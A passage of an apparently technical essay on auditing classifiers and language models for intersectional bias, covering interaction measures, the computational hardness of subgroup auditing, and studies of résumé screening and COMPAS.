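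Both sides can cite Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She wrote there that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", the line that Rahul and colleagues quote. But nine pages later she wrote that Black women experience discrimination in several ways. Sometimes it resembles what white women experience, and sometimes what Black men experience. Often it is "double-discrimination", the combined effect of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. Sometimes it is directed at Black women as such and is not a sum. An audit that looked only for an effect greater than the sum would cover this last kind but leave out double-discrimination, which she described as frequent.

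*Understanding unequal ageing* treats intersectionality as a framework for studying unequal power, not a hypothesis about a regression coefficient. The paper says it is an error to think that intersectionality concerns only interactions, or that finding no interactions disproves it. Health differences between intersectional groups are typically large and mostly additive.

A surplus can even be negative for a group that is worse off. *When social identities intersect* compared stunted growth among children in India. On its relative-risk scale, Muslim children from castes officially classed as "other backward classes" had a joint disparity of 0.17 compared with forward-caste Hindu children. The separate disparities were 0.16 for religion and 0.11 for caste, so the surplus was 0.17 − 0.16 − 0.11 = −0.10. A search for positive surpluses would have missed these children, although they were at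 least as disadvantaged as either group with a single disadvantage.

The accumulation view gives auditors the better first test, because a group can be badly off even when its surplus disadvantage is absent or negative. For example, the earlier classifier that narrowly passed the four-fifths rule on each attribute selected Black women at only 0.68 times the rate of white men. Its contrast is slightly above zero, so a test for surplus disadvantage would have cleared it too. Once the four rates have revealed a disparity, the contrast helps to show whether correcting each attribute separately would be enough.

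## More than two attributes, and third variables that are not protected

An auditor who has compared selection rates for every combination of sex and race can still miss a disparity that also involves disability. Repeating the comparison for sex and disability, and for race and disability, can still miss a disparity that appears only when all three attributes are considered together.

### A disparity that no pair of attributes shows

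Suppose that sex, race and disability are independent, and that each divides the applicants evenly. Code women, Black people and disabled people as 1, and let the classifier select everyone who has an even number of 1s. The selection rates are:

| | Not disabled | Disabled | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
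| Black women | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last column shows no disparity by sex and race, and the other two pairs of attributes give the same result. The auditor compares 12 groups and finds a selection rate of 50% in each, although the classifier selects everyone in four of the eight combinations of all three attributes and no one in the other four.

The same rule works for any number of attributes, d. Once the values of any d − 1 of them are fixed, the last attribute is equally likely to make the total even or odd, so the classifier selects half of the group. The prediction is therefore independent of every set of d − 1 attributes, even though all d together determine it. With ten attributes, an auditor could compare all 58,024 groups that leave at least one attribute unspecified and would find a selection rate of 50% in every one.

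The example is simplest when the attributes are evenly split and independent, but milder versions don't need either condition. One can start with a fair lottery, add the same number of selections to every full combination of attributes with an even number of 1s, and remove that number from every full combination with an odd number. Any group that leaves an attribute unspecified contains equally many combinations of each kind, so the changes cancel and its selection rate stays the same.

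The size of the smallest combination limits how large this kind of disparity can be, because a combination cannot gain or lose more selections than it has members. If the rarest of the 1,024 combinations of ten attributes contains one applicant in 100,000, the disparity can change at most about 1% of all decisions. If any combination is empty, the disparity cannot occur. The disparity an audit can miss therefore tends to shrink as the auditor checks larger sets of attributes.

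### Interactions among four variables

Three attributes and a prediction make four variables. For yes/no variables, Lancaster's general definition simply adds another bracket to the third central moment:

E[(A1 − p1)(A2 − p2)(A3 − p3)(Ŷ − q)].

This measure is −1/16 for the classifier in the table, so it detects the pattern. But it also responds to patterns that involve at most two variables at a time. If the variables split into two pairs that are independent of each other, the average of the product equals the product of the two pairs' covariances, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, is not zero in general.

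In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, the covariance of sex and race was 0.026. Suppose that a tenth of the applicants are disabled, regardless of sex and race, and that the classifier responds only to disability, selecting 12% of disabled applicants and 32% of the others. The covariance of disability and selection is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.20) = −0.018. Lancaster's four-way measure is therefore 0.026 × (−0.018) ≈ −0.0005, and with enough data, an auditor using it would report a four-way interaction that doesn't exist.

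Streitberg's definition fixes this by subtracting the missing products. A partition divides the variables into blocks, and each partition gives one product of distributions, with one factor per block. Streitberg adds up the products for all partitions. A partition with b blocks has the weight (b − 1)!, with a plus sign if b is odd and a minus sign if b is even. With four variables, the two definitions compare as follows:

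| Type of product | Number of products | Lancaster's weight | Streitberg's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P_1234 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P_123 P_4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| P_12 P_34 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| P_12 P_3 P_4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4 | 1 | −3 | −6 |

Lancaster's formula has no term for two blocks of two, so it cannot cancel a distribution that factorises that way. Streitberg's is zero whenever the variables split into independent blocks of any size. (The converse is false, as it is for three variables.)

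The repair requires much more computation as attributes are added, because the number of partitions grows quickly. Three variables have 5 partitions, four have 15 and five have 52. An audit with ten attributes has eleven variables, which have 678,570 partitions.

An auditor who tests single attributes first and then larger sets can often ignore the difference between the two definitions. In the disability example, the error is the product of a dependence between two attributes and a disparity on a third. With four variables, all such products are zero if no attribute shows a disparity by itself. More generally, if every smaller set of attributes shows parity, both measures equal the whole remaining departure from intersectional parity.

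### One test against all the attributes

An auditor can avoid partitions by treating all of a person's attributes as a single variable, as the earlier tests did with sex and race. Given enough data, HSIC, distance covariance or a chi-squared test will then detect the even-number rule for any number of attributes.

Lee and colleagues take this approach in the penalty they use to train fairer models, concatenated distance covariance (CCdCov). They compare it with joint distance covariance (JdCov), a penalty that also includes the dependence of the attributes on one another. JdCov therefore has the same flaw as other measures of joint independence when the attributes are dependent.

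Their experiment with COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, illustrates the problem. The protected attributes were sex, ethnicity and age, and age was strongly associated with ethnicity. As the researchers strengthened the CCdCov penalty, CCdCov fell from 0.0133 to 0.0004. When they strengthened the JdCov penalty instead, JdCov fell from 0.0236 to about 0.0060 and then stopped falling, because changing the predictions cannot remove the association between age and ethnicity. JdCov was still useful for training. At mild settings it made the groups' predictions about as similar as CCdCov did, with slightly better accuracy. But it is a poor choice for an audit, because it cannot reach zero for a fair model when the protected attributes are associated with each other.

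CCdCov can detect interactions only because it uses the straight-line distance between attribute vectors. If it instead added up the distances on each attribute, it would equal a sum of single-attribute terms and would miss the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women.

Even with the right distance, the signal weakens quickly as attributes are added. If each attribute is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the squared distance covariance is 0.25 when sex is the only attribute and the classifier selects one sex. For the even-number rule, it is 0.073 with two attributes, 0.031 with three and 0.0002 with ten. A test against the whole vector of attributes also doesn't identify which group is worse off.

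### Searching for the worst-treated group

To find that group, Kearns and colleagues start with a class of groups, G, that the auditor wants to protect. G might contain every conjunction of attribute values, such as "disabled Black women", or every group whose members score above a cut-off on some weighted sum of attributes. It can't contain every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. A classifier satisfies subgroup fairness if every group g in G meets the size-weighted tolerance described earlier, which requires the group's share of the population times the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate to be at most γ. This product, the group's weighted disparity, equals |P(g, Ŷ = 1) − P(g) P(Ŷ = 1)|, so it measures how far group membership and selection are from independence.

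The main obstacle is the time it takes to search all 2^d full combinations, not the amount of data. A sample of order d/ε² people is enough to estimate these quantities for every combination to within ε.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning. Suppose the classifier selects half of all applicants, and we try to predict its decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a group has a weighted disparity of w, then either predicting selection for everyone in the group and refusal for everyone else, or predicting the opposite, is right with probability 1/2 + 2w. In the example with Black men and white women, Black women have a weighted disparity of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so predicting refusal for them and selection for everyone else is right 75% of the time.

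The converse also holds, so any rule in G that is more accurate than a coin flip identifies an unfairly treated group or its complement. Finding such a rule whenever a good enough one exists is called weak agnostic learning. "Weak" means a small advantage over guessing is enough, and "agnostic" means no rule has to fit the data perfectly.

The same search can help train a fairer model. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a learner, which chooses classifiers, and an auditor, which looks for groups with unequal false positive rates. In the simpler of their two algorithms, each player responds in every round to the average of the other's past choices. The result is a random mixture of classifiers. The simpler algorithm converges only in the limit, while the other provably converges in a polynomial number of rounds, though each round takes longer. Both assume that the players can solve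 their learning problems, but in practice the researchers used fast regression methods instead.

### What the hardness result implies

Auditing is hard because agnostic learning is hard. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always audit groups defined by conjunctions or weighted sums in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

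Later results show that the problem can be hard even when groups are large and the attributes follow a familiar distribution. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proved hardness for weighted-sum groups when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended this to weighted sums with a cut-off of zero, so that every group contains exactly half of the population. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a group with even, say, a thousandth of the largest weighted disparity, assuming that learning with errors is hard. Learning with errors is a cryptographic problem that involves telling noisy equations with a secret solution from random numbers.

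These results concern growing numbers of attributes, so they do not affect an audit of sex and race, which has only four groups to check. They are also worst-case results. The equivalence with learning holds for each dataset separately, so if logistic regression can predict the decisions from the protected attributes in a particular dataset, it can also find an unfairly treated group there. In Huang and Juba's hard cases, the decisions follow a repeating wave along a secret direction in the attributes. A developer could construct such a classifier to evade an audit, but the disadvantaged group would be defined by a secret formula, and most people would not recognise it as a group.

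Because the search is computationally hard, a heuristic that reports no group may have missed one. When an algorithm does report a group, anyone can confirm the disparity by calculating one selection rate.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) compares GerryFair, the heuristic of Kearns and colleagues, with an optimisation program on samples of 50,000 people from five US census datasets. The program consistently found weighted-sum groups with notably larger disparities than GerryFair did, so GerryFair could pass a classifier that has a demonstrable violation.

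### Small groups and Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Molina and Loiseau's objection that size-weighting can hide small groups also applies when there are only two groups. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* gives the example of a majority with an 80% chance of a favourable decision and a minority with a 10% chance. If the minority's share of the population is m, its weighted disparity is 0.7 × m × (1 − m). This is 0.175 when the minority is half of the population, 0.063 when it is a tenth and 0.007 when it is a hundredth. With γ = 0.01, the classifier passes when the minority is a hundredth of the population, although its members still have only a 10% chance of a favourable decision. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

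The weighting also discounts small groups more than the unreliability of their rates justifies. The standard error of a group's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so weighting by the square root of its share would be enough to account for sampling noise. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, a minority of 1% has 1,000 members, which is easily enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 80%.

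A recent alternative is the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD). *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the largest difference between any subgroup's share of one set of people and its share of another. In an audit, the two sets are the people selected and the people refused, and the subgroups are all conjunctions of attribute values, including those that leave some attributes unspecified.

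The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but the sample size needed to estimate MSD grows only linearly. By the paper's formula, an auditor with ten yes/no attributes still needs about 78,000 selected and 78,000 refused people to be 95% confident that the true MSD is no more than 0.05 above the estimate. With twenty attributes, the auditor needs about 142,000 of each.

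The researchers find the worst subgroup with mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Unlike a heuristic, it can prove that no other subgroup is worse. Its worst-case running time is exponential, but on census data with up to 14 attributes and more than five billion possible subgroups, it almost always finished within ten minutes. The researchers excluded subgroups with fewer than ten people. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, makes the method available to auditors.

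MSD does not escape the objection about small groups. In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues prove that, for every subgroup,

difference in shares = weighted disparity / [q(1 − q)],

where q is the overall selection rate. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so MSD and the measure of Kearns and colleagues always pick out the same worst one. They can also fail to single one out. In the earlier example where the classifier selects no Black women, all four groups have a weighted disparity of 0.036 and therefore a difference in shares of 0.17. A program that looks for the largest value could return any of them, including Black men, who do best.

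When there are many groups, weighting disparities by group size can hide strong dependence. Under the even-number rule with ten attributes, the attributes determine every decision, but the largest weighted disparity is 1/1,024 × 1/2, or about 0.0005, and MSD is about 0.002. Few auditors would set a tolerance low enough to flag either value.

### When the third variable is an ordinary feature

Everything so far assumes that the auditor has recorded all the variables that matter. Now suppose that the only protected attribute is sex, A, and that the classifier also knows whether each applicant's address is urban or rural. Call this feature U, and suppose that it is a fair coin flip, independent of sex. Code women and urban addresses as 1. The classifier computes Ŷ = A XOR U, where XOR (exclusive or) means that it selects an applicant if exactly one of the two values is 1:

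| | Urban | Rural | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |

This is the two-coin pattern again, with address in place of race. Address is not a protected attribute, so an audit has no intersectional group to check. The classifier satisfies parity for every protected group, even though changing any applicant's sex while keeping their address the same would have reversed the decision.

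*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) calls this masked disparity. In its example, a company shows an advertisement for a software job to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. Men and women see it equally often, but qualified women never see it.

They measure the disparity with mutual information, which is the average amount, in bits, that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the example with addresses, the decision alone gives no information about a person's sex, and neither does the address. Together they reveal it completely, which is worth one bit. Information that two variables provide only in combination is called synergy. A framework known as partial information decomposition separates it from the information that only one of the variables provides and from the information that both provide:

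I(A; (Ŷ, U)) = unique to Ŷ + unique to U + redundant + synergistic.

Dutta and colleagues calculate the unique part for Ŷ by considering all joint distributions with the same (A, Ŷ) and (A, U) marginals as the real one, and taking the smallest amount of information that Ŷ can add about A once U is known. Here A is independent of Ŷ and of U, each taken separately, so that minimum is zero. The other non-synergistic terms are also zero, so all of the information is synergistic.

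Synergy is closely related to the Lancaster interaction. If sex is independent of the feature and also of the decision, one is zero exactly when the other is, so an auditor can run the earlier test with the feature in place of race. Otherwise, one can be zero when the other is not. For example, the earlier table with selection rates of 67%, 50%, 50% and 33% has no Lancaster interaction, but the decision and race together contain about 0.02 bits of synergistic information about sex.

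Dutta and colleagues define total disparity as the information that the decision provides about the protected attribute once all the other causes of the decision are known. Masked disparity is this total minus I(A; Ŷ), the part that is visible without knowing those causes. For the classifier that uses addresses, the total is one bit, and all of it is masked.

Whether a masked disparity is objectionable depends on what masks it. Suppose U is a coin that the program flips afresh for each applicant, rather than an address. Then every man and every woman has a 50% chance of selection, and the classifier is effectively a lottery. In earlier work, the researchers counted a masked disparity only if the mask came from a feature critical to the job. They later dropped this restriction because the disparity in the job advertisement could go uncounted if nobody had classified the coding score as critical.

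Comparing men and women within each value of a feature can also produce false alarms. In another of their examples, an applicant's ability is 0 or 1, with equal probability for men and women, but a biased coding test adds a point to every man's score. The employer ignores the test and uses samples of the applicants' code to select exactly those with an ability of 1:

| Test score | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
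| 0 | (none) | Refused |
| 1 | Refused | Selected |
| 2 | Selected | (none) |

Among people who scored 1, the employer selects every woman and no man, although sex does not influence the decisions. The gap arises because a score of 1 means different things for men and women. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based on observed data alone can meet all their requirements for separating the disparity that critical features explain from the rest. An auditor therefore needs to know how a feature came about, and in particular whether sex affects it, before treating a gap among people with the same value of that feature as masked disparity.

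## Evidence from real classifiers and language models

There is little evidence on how often real systems pass on each attribute but fail on the combination. The closest studies each examine a few datasets or models rather than a representative sample, so they cannot give a rate. None of them applied the Lancaster test to a deployed classifier.

When a study reports a disparity between intersectional groups, there are three possible explanations:

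- **Cancellation.** The gaps on each attribute are small because differences between subgroups offset each other. Single-attribute audits miss this pattern.
- **Accumulation.** At least one attribute already shows a gap, so a single-attribute audit would raise the alarm, though it might understate the problem.
- **Sampling noise.** The subgroups are so small, or so numerous, that chance could produce the disparity.

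Telling these apart requires the rate and size of every subgroup, which many studies do not publish.

### Models trained to pass single-attribute checks

In an ordinary model, subgroup differences cancel out only by coincidence. They are more likely to cancel out when a developer trains the model to equalise the rates on each attribute separately, because this training removes the single-attribute gaps but does not directly limit the interaction between attributes.

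Kearns and colleagues tested this possibility in one version of their paper on fairness gerrymandering, using data on 1,994 US communities. Their model predicted whether a community was in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes were mostly racial statistics, such as each racial group's share of the residents or of the police force. They split each attribute at its mean, which gave 36 groups, and trained the model to equalise false positive rates across them. The false positive rate is the share of low-crime communities that the model labels high-crime. After 13 rounds of training, the disparities were all below 0.03.

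They then searched for groups defined by a weighted sum of the attributes and found one, containing 67% of the communities, with a false positive rate 0.26 above the overall rate, an increase of 61%. The group consisted roughly of communities with relatively many Black or Hispanic police officers, or relatively few Asian ones.

At face value, this is cancellation, but the false positive figures are hard to reconcile with the model's reported error. If 0.26 is a 61% increase, the overall false positive rate was about 0.43. Since 70% of the communities were low-crime, false positives alone would give the model a 30% error rate, no better than labelling every community low-crime. Yet Kearns and colleagues describe its error as not far above the best attainable, about 12%. The December 2018 version of the paper leaves this experiment out.

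The search method was also poorly suited to finding pure cancellation. It used a linear regression on the attributes, and the coefficients are all zero when the decisions are uncorrelated with every attribute. It would therefore miss the unfairness of the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. Any unfairness it found in the crime data must have come from correlations that remained after training. Splitting each attribute at its mean could have hidden some of these correlations.

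The same researchers then ran a fuller comparison in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). They trained linear models on four datasets, constraining some to have similar false positive rates across the groups defined by each single attribute, and others across all groups that a weighted sum of attributes can define.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup disparities under single-attribute constraints |
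| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Much larger than under subgroup constraints |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | Much larger |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | Much larger, with no steady relationship to single-attribute gaps |
| Law School (bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | Almost the same |

The number of attributes does not explain the exception, since Adult has fewer than Law School.

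Kearns and colleagues measured the disparities with their size-weighted formula. On the crime data, a model with no fairness constraint had a largest disparity of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Subgroup constraints reduced it to below 0.005, while the model's error rose from 12% to 16%. These figures cast further doubt on the earlier experiment. Even if its group had included every high-crime community, the group's low-crime members would have made up 37% of the data, giving a weighted disparity of about 0.10, almost four times that of the unconstrained model.

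Chance is a particular concern in the Student data. The lowest weighted disparity there was 0.002 with single-attribute constraints and zero with subgroup constraints. In a dataset of 396 people, 0.002 amounts to less than one extra false positive. The researchers treated each dataset as the whole population and did not test whether their findings would hold in new data.

The crime and income results are therefore the best evidence that cancellation can survive, or even result from, an attempt to make a model fair. They do not prove an interaction, because the published curves show only the worst weighted disparity for each model. Small gaps left on several attributes could also have produced that disparity by adding up within one group.

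Disparities were easier to see in the model trained without fairness constraints. In a separate check on the crime data, Kearns and colleagues defined 400 groups using only each community's white and Black population shares. The unconstrained model wrongly labelled mostly white communities high-crime more often than mostly Black ones, and 61% of the groups had a weighted disparity above 0.02. An auditor who compared communities by white share alone would probably have noticed the difference in error rates.

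### Gaps that one attribute already reveals

The best-known intersectional audit, *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found a case of accumulation. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. Their error rates were also 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. An audit of either attribute alone would have found a serious problem, but not how high the error rates were for darker-skinned women.

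Accumulation also fits the experiments of Molina and Loiseau, in which adding up the single-attribute gaps gave a reasonable estimate of the intersectional disparity.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) added names to 554 résumés. They used three language models to measure how closely each résumé matched the descriptions of 571 jobs, and counted the top 10% as selected. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. Comparing names by race alone revealed a disparity, with White-associated names having a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%.

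The comparisons between intersectional groups add information about who lost out:

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White men and Black men | 100% of tests | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% |

Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the intersectional biases are more than the sum of the race and gender biases. The race effect was much stronger among men, which suggests an interaction, but the percentages are based on counts of significant tests, not selections, so they cannot be used to calculate an interaction contrast. Such counts can also seem contradictory, as when male names won more of the overall gender tests but female names won more often within each race.

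The race result also depended on the choice of names. In the main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, roughly matching the relative sizes of the two populations. When the researchers used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

Adding more résumés does not reduce the noise that comes from the choice of names. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), an audit of GPT-3.5, used 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. With so few names per group, the effect of one unusual name can be mistaken for a combined effect of race and gender.

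*FAIRE* (2025) found racial gaps in every model it tested, which again suggests accumulation. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) is harder to classify because it compares résumés with a name to the same résumés without one. One model, for instance, scored an underqualified résumé lower whenever it had a name, whether the name was male or female, Black, Hispanic or white. Because that penalty applied to every group, it doesn't necessarily create a gap between groups.

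### Race gaps that reverse between men and women

Two studies come closer to the three-way dependence that single-attribute audits can miss. In both, the overall race gap is small, but the race gaps among men and among women run in opposite directions.

The first is a study in which An and colleagues had GPT score résumés under randomly assigned names. According to the preprint, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), women scored 0.452 points higher than men, and Black candidates scored 0.074 points lower than white candidates. Taken together, everyone except white men averaged 0.099 points more than white men did. If the four groups were equal in size, these three differences determine each group's average score relative to white men:

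| | White | Black | Black minus white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Women | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.16 |
| Both sexes | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.07 |

The interaction contrast is 0.38 − 0.22 + 0.30 = 0.46 points, about six times the overall race gap. Black men score well below white men, but Black women score above white women, so the two differences largely cancel in the overall gap.

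Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The preprint reports the race gap as significant at the 10% level, which implies a standard error of no more than about 0.045. If the groups are equal in size, the standard error of the contrast is twice that of the race gap, so the contrast is at least five standard errors from zero.

An audit of race at the usual 5% level would therefore have missed the disadvantage to Black men. An audit of sex would have flagged the model, but only for favouring women. The race gap is a case of cancellation, but the model would not have passed both audits. The study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. *AI in hiring*, the researchers' summary on VoxDev, reports the same pattern in leading models, which favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications.

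The second study concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, trained their own model to predict people's COMPAS scores from demographic data and arrest histories. They then compared its average error, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low:

| | White | Non-white | Non-white minus white |
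| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 0.290 | 0.294 | +0.004 |
| Women | 0.287 | 0.252 | −0.035 |
| Both sexes | 0.289 | 0.286 | −0.003 |

Overall, the model's error is 1.0% higher for white people than for non-white people. It is 13.9% higher for white women than for non-white women, but 1.4% lower for white men than for non-white men. The gap among women has little effect on the overall gap because men make up about 80% of the data. The contrast is −0.035 − 0.004 = −0.039, so the model is more accurate for non-white women than the separate effects of sex and race would predict.

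As in the résumé study, testing the other attribute alone reveals a disparity. Combining the published errors with the group sizes gives an average error of about 0.293 for men and 0.266 for women, which is 9% lower.

The COMPAS result is also much less certain. Germino and colleagues give no confidence intervals and reserved only a fifth of the data for testing, which leaves roughly 150 white women and 220 non-white women. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, both the race gap among women and the contrast are only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so sampling noise could explain them.

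In the other two datasets with both attributes, the race gap was visible without splitting the data by sex. For a model that predicted undergraduate grades, the error was 14.1% lower for white students than for non-white students, and the gap was similar for men and women. For a model that predicted income, the error was 26.8% higher for people who were neither Black nor Hispanic than for those who were. This gap was 48.6% among men and slightly reversed among women, so the income model has both an overall race gap and what looks like a large interaction between race and sex.

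### Benchmarks that test combinations of attributes

Recent benchmarks for language models test combinations of attributes directly, but most of their metrics don't measure what an auditor of selection rates wants to find out.

The largest set of test questions is ComFair, from *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It was built by adding attributes to existing questions. For example, "female employee" becomes "older female employee", while the rest of the question stays the same. ComFair has 479,066 of these new questions, each paired with its original. The paper uses them to test ten models on recognising bias, choosing the less biased option, continuing a text and holding a conversation.

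For the first two tasks, Zhang and colleagues count how often adding an attribute makes a correct answer wrong (aggravation) and how often it makes a wrong answer correct (masking). These changes can offset each other. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and adding an attribute makes 2% of the correct answers wrong and 18% of the wrong answers correct. Then 18 answers change in each direction, and accuracy stays at 90%. They found changes in both directions even where overall performance barely changed. In the two writing tasks, the changes in bias scores were larger and more one-sided, and the ranking of the models also varied with the attributes included.

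This offsetting resembles cancellation, but it occurs across questions rather than groups of people. A model could lose the same amount of accuracy whenever a question mentions a second attribute, without any disparity between groups. To find an interaction between age and gender, for example, an auditor would need comparable results for older women, younger women, older men and younger men. Zhang and colleagues describe ComFair as a test of sensitivity, not a model of how identities are distributed in the population.

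Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status. Some questions give too little information to identify the person being asked about, so the correct answer is "unknown". The models usually gave that answer, which left few other answers to compare across groups. For example, if a model answered "unknown" to 98% of 1,000 questions about one group, only 20 other answers would be left, and a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

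When the questions did contain enough information, stereotypes affected accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. On questions about race and socioeconomic status, the models were more accurate when the correct answer fitted a stereotype, but on questions about race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate when the correct answer contradicted one.

Boufaied and colleagues also found that outcomes could be uneven across intersectional groups even where the measured disparity was low. The low figures came from measures of disparity among the intersectional groups themselves, so this result does not show that separate comparisons by race and by gender miss such unevenness. The models also gave inconsistent answers when a question was repeated, so part of any small gap in a single run may be noise.

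Neither benchmark's main measures separate cancellation from accumulation or isolate interactions in the way that the screen of Rahul and colleagues does.

### A language model that passes both checks

The closest match to a system that passes on both attributes comes from a large résumé audit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a telephone interview for about 6,000 real job postings. In each of 24,024 pairs per model, the candidates differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. For 13 of the models, the audit also compared 48,048 pairs of men and women.

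The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and male names by 1.92. These two gaps accumulate, and each is visible when its attribute is tested alone. Models released from 2024 onward either showed no significant race gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Of the 13 models tested on both attributes, only Claude 3 Haiku has a gap large enough that it would fail the four-fifths rule. It invited about a quarter of the candidates, so its 5.80-point gap gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79. Statistical significance is a stricter standard, and only GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, passes it on both attributes. Its race gap was 0.14 points in favour of Black names and its gender gap was 0.11 points in favour of men, and both confidence intervals include zero.

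Gao and colleagues collected decisions for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, but they report only the race and gender gaps, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.4-mini also treats these four groups equally. Changing only the race associated with the name reversed the model's decision in 7.4% of pairs, but the reversals were almost equally common in each direction, so the race gap stayed small.

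The published counts limit how large a hidden interaction could be. In the gender comparison, GPT-5.4-mini chose only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684. Half of all pairs had white names and half had Black names. The interaction would be largest if all the decisions favouring men came from the white pairs and all those favouring women came from the Black pairs. White men would then be 7.2 points ahead of white women, and Black women 7.0 points ahead of Black men, for a contrast of about 14 points.

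The model invited 81% of the candidates in this comparison. If there was no race gap, the most extreme pattern would be invitation rates of about 85% for white men and Black women and about 77% for white women and Black men. The impact ratio would still be above 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. The counts therefore rule out a severe hidden disparity between these groups, at least for this prompt and with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, as it was in the audit.

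A smaller interaction is still possible, and the existing data could be enough to detect it. If the results for Black and white names are roughly independent, the confidence interval for the gender gap implies a standard error of about 0.25 points for the contrast. A test of the four unpublished rates would then detect a true contrast of 0.7 points about 80% of the time.

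## When a detected dependence counts as discrimination

Suppose an auditor obtains the four unpublished rates for GPT-5.4-mini, or for another model that passes on both attributes, and finds a Lancaster interaction. The case for calling the model discriminatory would run as follows:

1. Men and women have equal selection rates, and so do Black and white people.
2. The Lancaster interaction Δ_L between sex, race and the decision is not zero.
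3. Therefore the four intersectional groups have different selection rates.
4. Therefore the model discriminates.

If Δ_L is not zero, the four groups' selection rates must differ, because equal rates would make it zero. This holds whether or not the rates are equal on each attribute separately. If they are, the interaction accounts for the whole disparity. Concluding that the model discriminates also requires a premise about which differences are wrongful, and people who accept everything else can disagree about that premise. If any difference in selection rates is unfair, the conclusion follows. If a difference is unfair only when equally qualified people have unequal chances, the auditor needs to know who was qualified. If it is unfair only when someone's sex or race affected the decision, the auditor needs to know how the model reached that decision.

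In American employment law, a disparate treatment claim concerns the reason for a decision. A disparate impact claim starts from unequal results, but the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the worker can reply that an equally effective alternative would have had less impact. A non-zero Δ_L can therefore serve at most as initial evidence in a disparate impact claim.

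### When the true outcomes are crossed

The argument is hardest to defend when the qualifications themselves follow the crossed pattern. Suppose that the 300 people selected in the mild version of the earlier 1,000-applicant pool are exactly the people who can do the job. They are 125 white men, 115 white women, 34 Black men and 26 Black women, so 42.5% of the Black men are qualified but only 21.7% of the Black women.

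A perfect predictor selects exactly these 300 people. Its Lancaster interaction is c = −0.01 and its impact ratio for Black women is 0.51, yet its error rates are zero in every group.

The usual standard for such cases is equalised odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines it as independence between the prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A among people with the same true outcome Y. For yes/no variables, the condition is

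P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every value a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

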